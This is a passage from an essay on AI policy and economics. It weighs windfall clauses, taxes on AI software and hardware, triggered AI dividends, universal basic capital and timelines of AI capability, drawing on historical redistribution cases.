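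Britain's government responded to the Luddites and the Swing rioters mainly with force. Many governments built welfare states by copying their neighbours, and some of the most durable reforms, such as Norway's waterfall laws, were not a response to any threat of revolution. Carvalho's claim that all the advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolution is therefore too simple.

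Angry workers might not demand redistribution either. *What is Work For?* (2026) found in a large survey that workers who valued work for its community supported redistribution slightly more if they expected AI to replace their job. But in Britain, people who saw work as transactional were keener to dismantle existing political institutions than people who enjoyed work for its own sake.

### What would be left to tax

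Governments also have to decide which income to claim. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models production as needing both machines and instructions, which people or AI can supply. In the model, workers keep a substantial share of income as long as some essential tasks require people, because human work remains scarce. Once AI can do every task, instructions become plentiful, and the scarce input is the hardware that carries them out, especially computing equipment and robots. The hardware owners' share of income then approaches 100%.

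In this model, the shares of income going to AI software and to labour both eventually fall towards zero. Suppose software's share falls from 10% of national income to 1%, while hardware's rises from 30% to 90%. A 20% tax on software income would raise 2% of national income at first and 0.2% later. Revenue from the same tax on hardware income would rise from 6% to 18% of national income. A tax on tokens, which Bores supports, could therefore help for a while, but its revenue would shrink just as people came to depend on it.

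Growiec and colleagues conclude that inequality could be permanently reduced by universal basic capital, under which everyone owns a share of the machines, or by a universal basic income that governments fund by taxing capital and raise in line with capital income. Both policies would work better with international agreement, because owners could otherwise move their capital abroad. They also discuss a proposal to make companies buy permits before building robots or computing capacity, with the revenue going to citizens. Like Norway's licences, the permits would set the terms before companies built anything, and companies would find them harder to avoid than a later tax.

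The result depends on competition. The model doesn't specify a market structure, but it assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. If one company controlled the only highly capable AI, it could charge far more than the AI costs to run, and software profits would not decline.

### Reasons to wait

So the income might end up with hardware owners or with the developer of the best model. Carvalho adds that it could go to companies that build products on other companies' models. In the late 1990s investors expected Cisco, which made internet equipment, to profit most from the internet, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did much better. A tax designed in 2026 for the leading AI developers could easily miss the companies that earn the most from AI in 2036.

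A tax on AI profits could also raise too little at first. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which one company controls AI. When AI first starts replacing workers, the company's profits grow more slowly than those workers' losses, so even a tax that took all the profit would not fully compensate them. The government would also have to tax people whose pay rises because they help build AI. Later, the profits grow large enough to cover all the compensation. The model assumes that displaced workers find other, worse-paid jobs. If many found none, the early shortfall would be larger.

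Early rules can also deter investors. CSIS argues that the Biden administration attached so many social and environmental conditions to its subsidies that it delayed or discouraged the investment it wanted. Norway's experience suggests that how a rule is designed matters more than when it is introduced. Reversion cost investors little at the outset, and companies kept building.

Past false alarms are a stronger argument for waiting. Vickers and Ziebarth observe that people often worry about technology when it seems to be advancing quickly but the economy is growing slowly. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen feared that innovation was running out, shortly before the long postwar boom. Alarm over automation in the early 1960s faded as soon as employers needed workers again.

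Vickers and Ziebarth think it would be "foolish" to draw a list of specific measures from this history, because governments have always had to improvise. They would rather rich countries experiment, for example by studying a basic income, without rushing into radical change. This is sound advice about detailed plans, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Disability insurance could support former factory workers only because Congress had created it decades before they needed it. In these cases, acting on a problem that soon shrank also did less harm than failing to act on one that grew. The training law of 1962 partly addressed a problem that soon shrank, and it did little harm. Parliament's refusal to set a minimum wage in 1808 left handloom weavers with no protection as their pay collapsed.

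### The windfall clause

A government or company can also fix the rules now and pay only if the gains arrive. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of world output, and would work like income tax bands:

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
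|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

They take the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. The next $2.412 trillion falls in the 1% band and the remaining $2.32 trillion in the 20% band, so it owes

1% × $2.412 trillion + 20% × $2.32 trillion ≈ $488 billion

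This is just under a tenth of its profit. Shared equally among ten billion people, it would come to about $49 each per year. That would mean a lot in the poorest countries but could not replace anyone's wages in a rich one.

The promise costs a company little when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of ever earning such profits. If the payments began in 2060 and continued permanently, discounting them at their 10% rate would give closer to $1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the 20% band would begin at annual profits of about $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has earned.

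*The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that taxation might be better overall. But a windfall clause needs only the companies' consent, and it could send money abroad. A national tax on American AI companies would mostly benefit Americans, just as Norway's oil money benefits Norwegians. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend system to address this problem. None of the reforms in the historical cases set out to share the gains with people in other countries, so there is little precedent.

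### Do such promises hold?

A company that owed $488 billion a year could spend tens of billions to escape the promise and still save money. It might move its profits to a business that had not signed, or refuse to pay. A law student's essay, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, warns that English courts might not award adequate damages. The contract could state how to calculate damages, but a court might strike out that term as a penalty.

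Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more hopeful. In their model of companies competing to develop transformative AI, signing a windfall clause often benefits the companies, and they rarely want to withdraw even after learning how capable their rivals are. But a company that has won and must pay is in a different position from one that has only learned that a rival is ahead.

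OpenAI provides a small real-world test of a promise to share future AI profits. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. A restructuring in 2025 removed the cap, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead. If OpenAI became extremely profitable, the nonprofit would now get roughly a quarter of the gains, whereas under the cap it would have received most of them. OpenAI dropped the cap while it was still losing money, so the promise failed well before profits reached the scale the windfall clause is meant to cover.

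Public promises have done better when they were hard to change and someone had a strong interest in defending them. German workers, for example, had a legal claim to their insurance, while American miners had none to their welfare fund. A windfall clause would probably be safer if companies handed over shares or warrants at the start, so that the public already owned something when the profits came.

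### A dividend with a trigger

Alex Bores proposed an AI Dividend that would be set in law rather than promised privately, and would start paying out when economic statistics crossed a threshold. He compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). A House bill that Fortune describes would similarly raise a tax on large AI companies automatically if unemployment climbed.

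Consider an invented rule. Payments begin when the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have jobs falls more than 3 percentage points below its level when the law passed. Using this age group avoids mistaking retirement for job loss. Each adult then receives

$1,000 a year × (fall in percentage points − 3)

If the share fell from 80% to 74.5%, each adult would get $2,500. Paying about 270 million adults would cost $675 billion a year. A 10% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales at their late-2026 rate would raise about $11 billion, so taxable sales would have to grow about sixtyfold to cover the cost. As in Jackson and Kanik's model, people could lose their jobs before AI companies earned enough to compensate them. Until then, the government would have to borrow or use other taxes.

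The choice of trigger matters just as much. Handloom weavers mostly had work, so an unemployment trigger would have missed them, while a wage trigger would have caught their losses early. An unemployment trigger set at 5% would have paid out in 1961, when the main problem was weak spending rather than automation. That error would have been forgivable, because giving households money helps in a slump whatever its cause.

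Congress could also repeal a trigger before or after it took effect. Alaska's legislature has paid smaller dividends than the formula in state law would produce.

### How much time is there?

The main reforms for factory workers took anywhere from roughly fifteen years, in the United States, to about fifty, in Britain. Most forecast timelines for AI progress are much shorter. In January 2025, Carvalho reported expectations that AI would match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks in under five years.

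METR, a research group that tests AI, measures how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks, and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year's full-time work, in

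3.6 months × log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 22 months

AI may be able to do a task well before it is used for that task throughout the economy. Vickers and Ziebarth expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, because its users must first make other investments. Cars needed roads, and electric motors needed rearranged factories. Growiec and colleagues also find that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding, and suggest similar reasons. However, unlike electric motors, AI might do some of the reorganising itself, which could speed its spread.

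Slow technological change gives governments time to act, but it may also remove the pressure to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that earlier changes gave people and institutions time to adapt because they took decades. Handloom weavers had decades, as have routine workers since 1980, yet neither group won much.

The lags are also a poor guide to how long a government needs to act. Norway drafted its first waterfall law within days, and Roosevelt signed the bill for the Tennessee Valley Authority about ten weeks after taking office. British weavers asked for a minimum wage long before any workers had the votes or unions to insist on one. Most of the delay in such cases was the time people needed to gain power. Faster AI progress would not shorten that time, and could lengthen it if workers were losing leverage.

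### Giving people assets in advance

This is why Huang and Manning doubt that a windfall clause or a basic income would come in time. When most people needed the money, they might already be too weak to insist on it. Huang and Manning instead want "predistribution", which means giving people access to income-producing skills, tools and property before AI replaces their work. The idea goes back to Meade, and the philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's phrase "property-owning democracy".

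Their suggestions include training, affordable AI tools, an allowance of computing time for everyone and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. For example, a haulage company might give the fund shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and the drivers it replaced would receive some of the shares. Buyers of Norwegian waterfalls likewise gave up something in return for a new right.

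Huang and Manning point to the GI Bill of 1944, which helped American veterans pay for college and buy homes. CSIS adds the Homestead Act, which transferred 270 million acres of public land to settlers. Both spread property widely, though the GI Bill left out many Black veterans and the homesteaders' land came at the expense of Native peoples. Neither is a clear case of foresight about technology, and the GI Bill came out of a mass war. Norway's oil is a better example of foresight than Huang and Manning realise. They say the government asserted its rights when a company struck oil in 1967, but it had done so four years earlier.

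Training is the weakest part of the case if AI becomes able to do everything, because new skills would earn people little. Huang and Manning reply that people could still own AI and delegate work to it. But if everyone could run the same AI accountant, competition would push the price of accounting down to the cost of the computing, and the income would go to whoever owned the computers. Customers would benefit from lower prices, but to earn much from AI, people would need a share of the hardware as well as access to the tools.

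They might also sell their shares too soon. The sellers of the Ålfoten falls got less than a hundredth of the later price. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that universal basic capital works only if people can't sell or accumulate it. But someone who can't sell a share can't use it to start a business or pay for an emergency.

Small stakes would provide little income in any case. Giving every American $1,000 of shares would cost about $342 billion. If the shares rose tenfold, each person would have $10,000 and could draw about $500 a year.

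Owning assets also does less to solve the problem of power than Huang and Manning suggest. Small shareholders rely on courts and governments to stop larger ones from diluting or seizing what they own. If powerful people no longer needed the rest of the population, as Carvalho fears, they might not respect other people's property. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of its oil fund for fifty years, but throughout that time Alaskans could vote and the oil companies needed access to the state's land.
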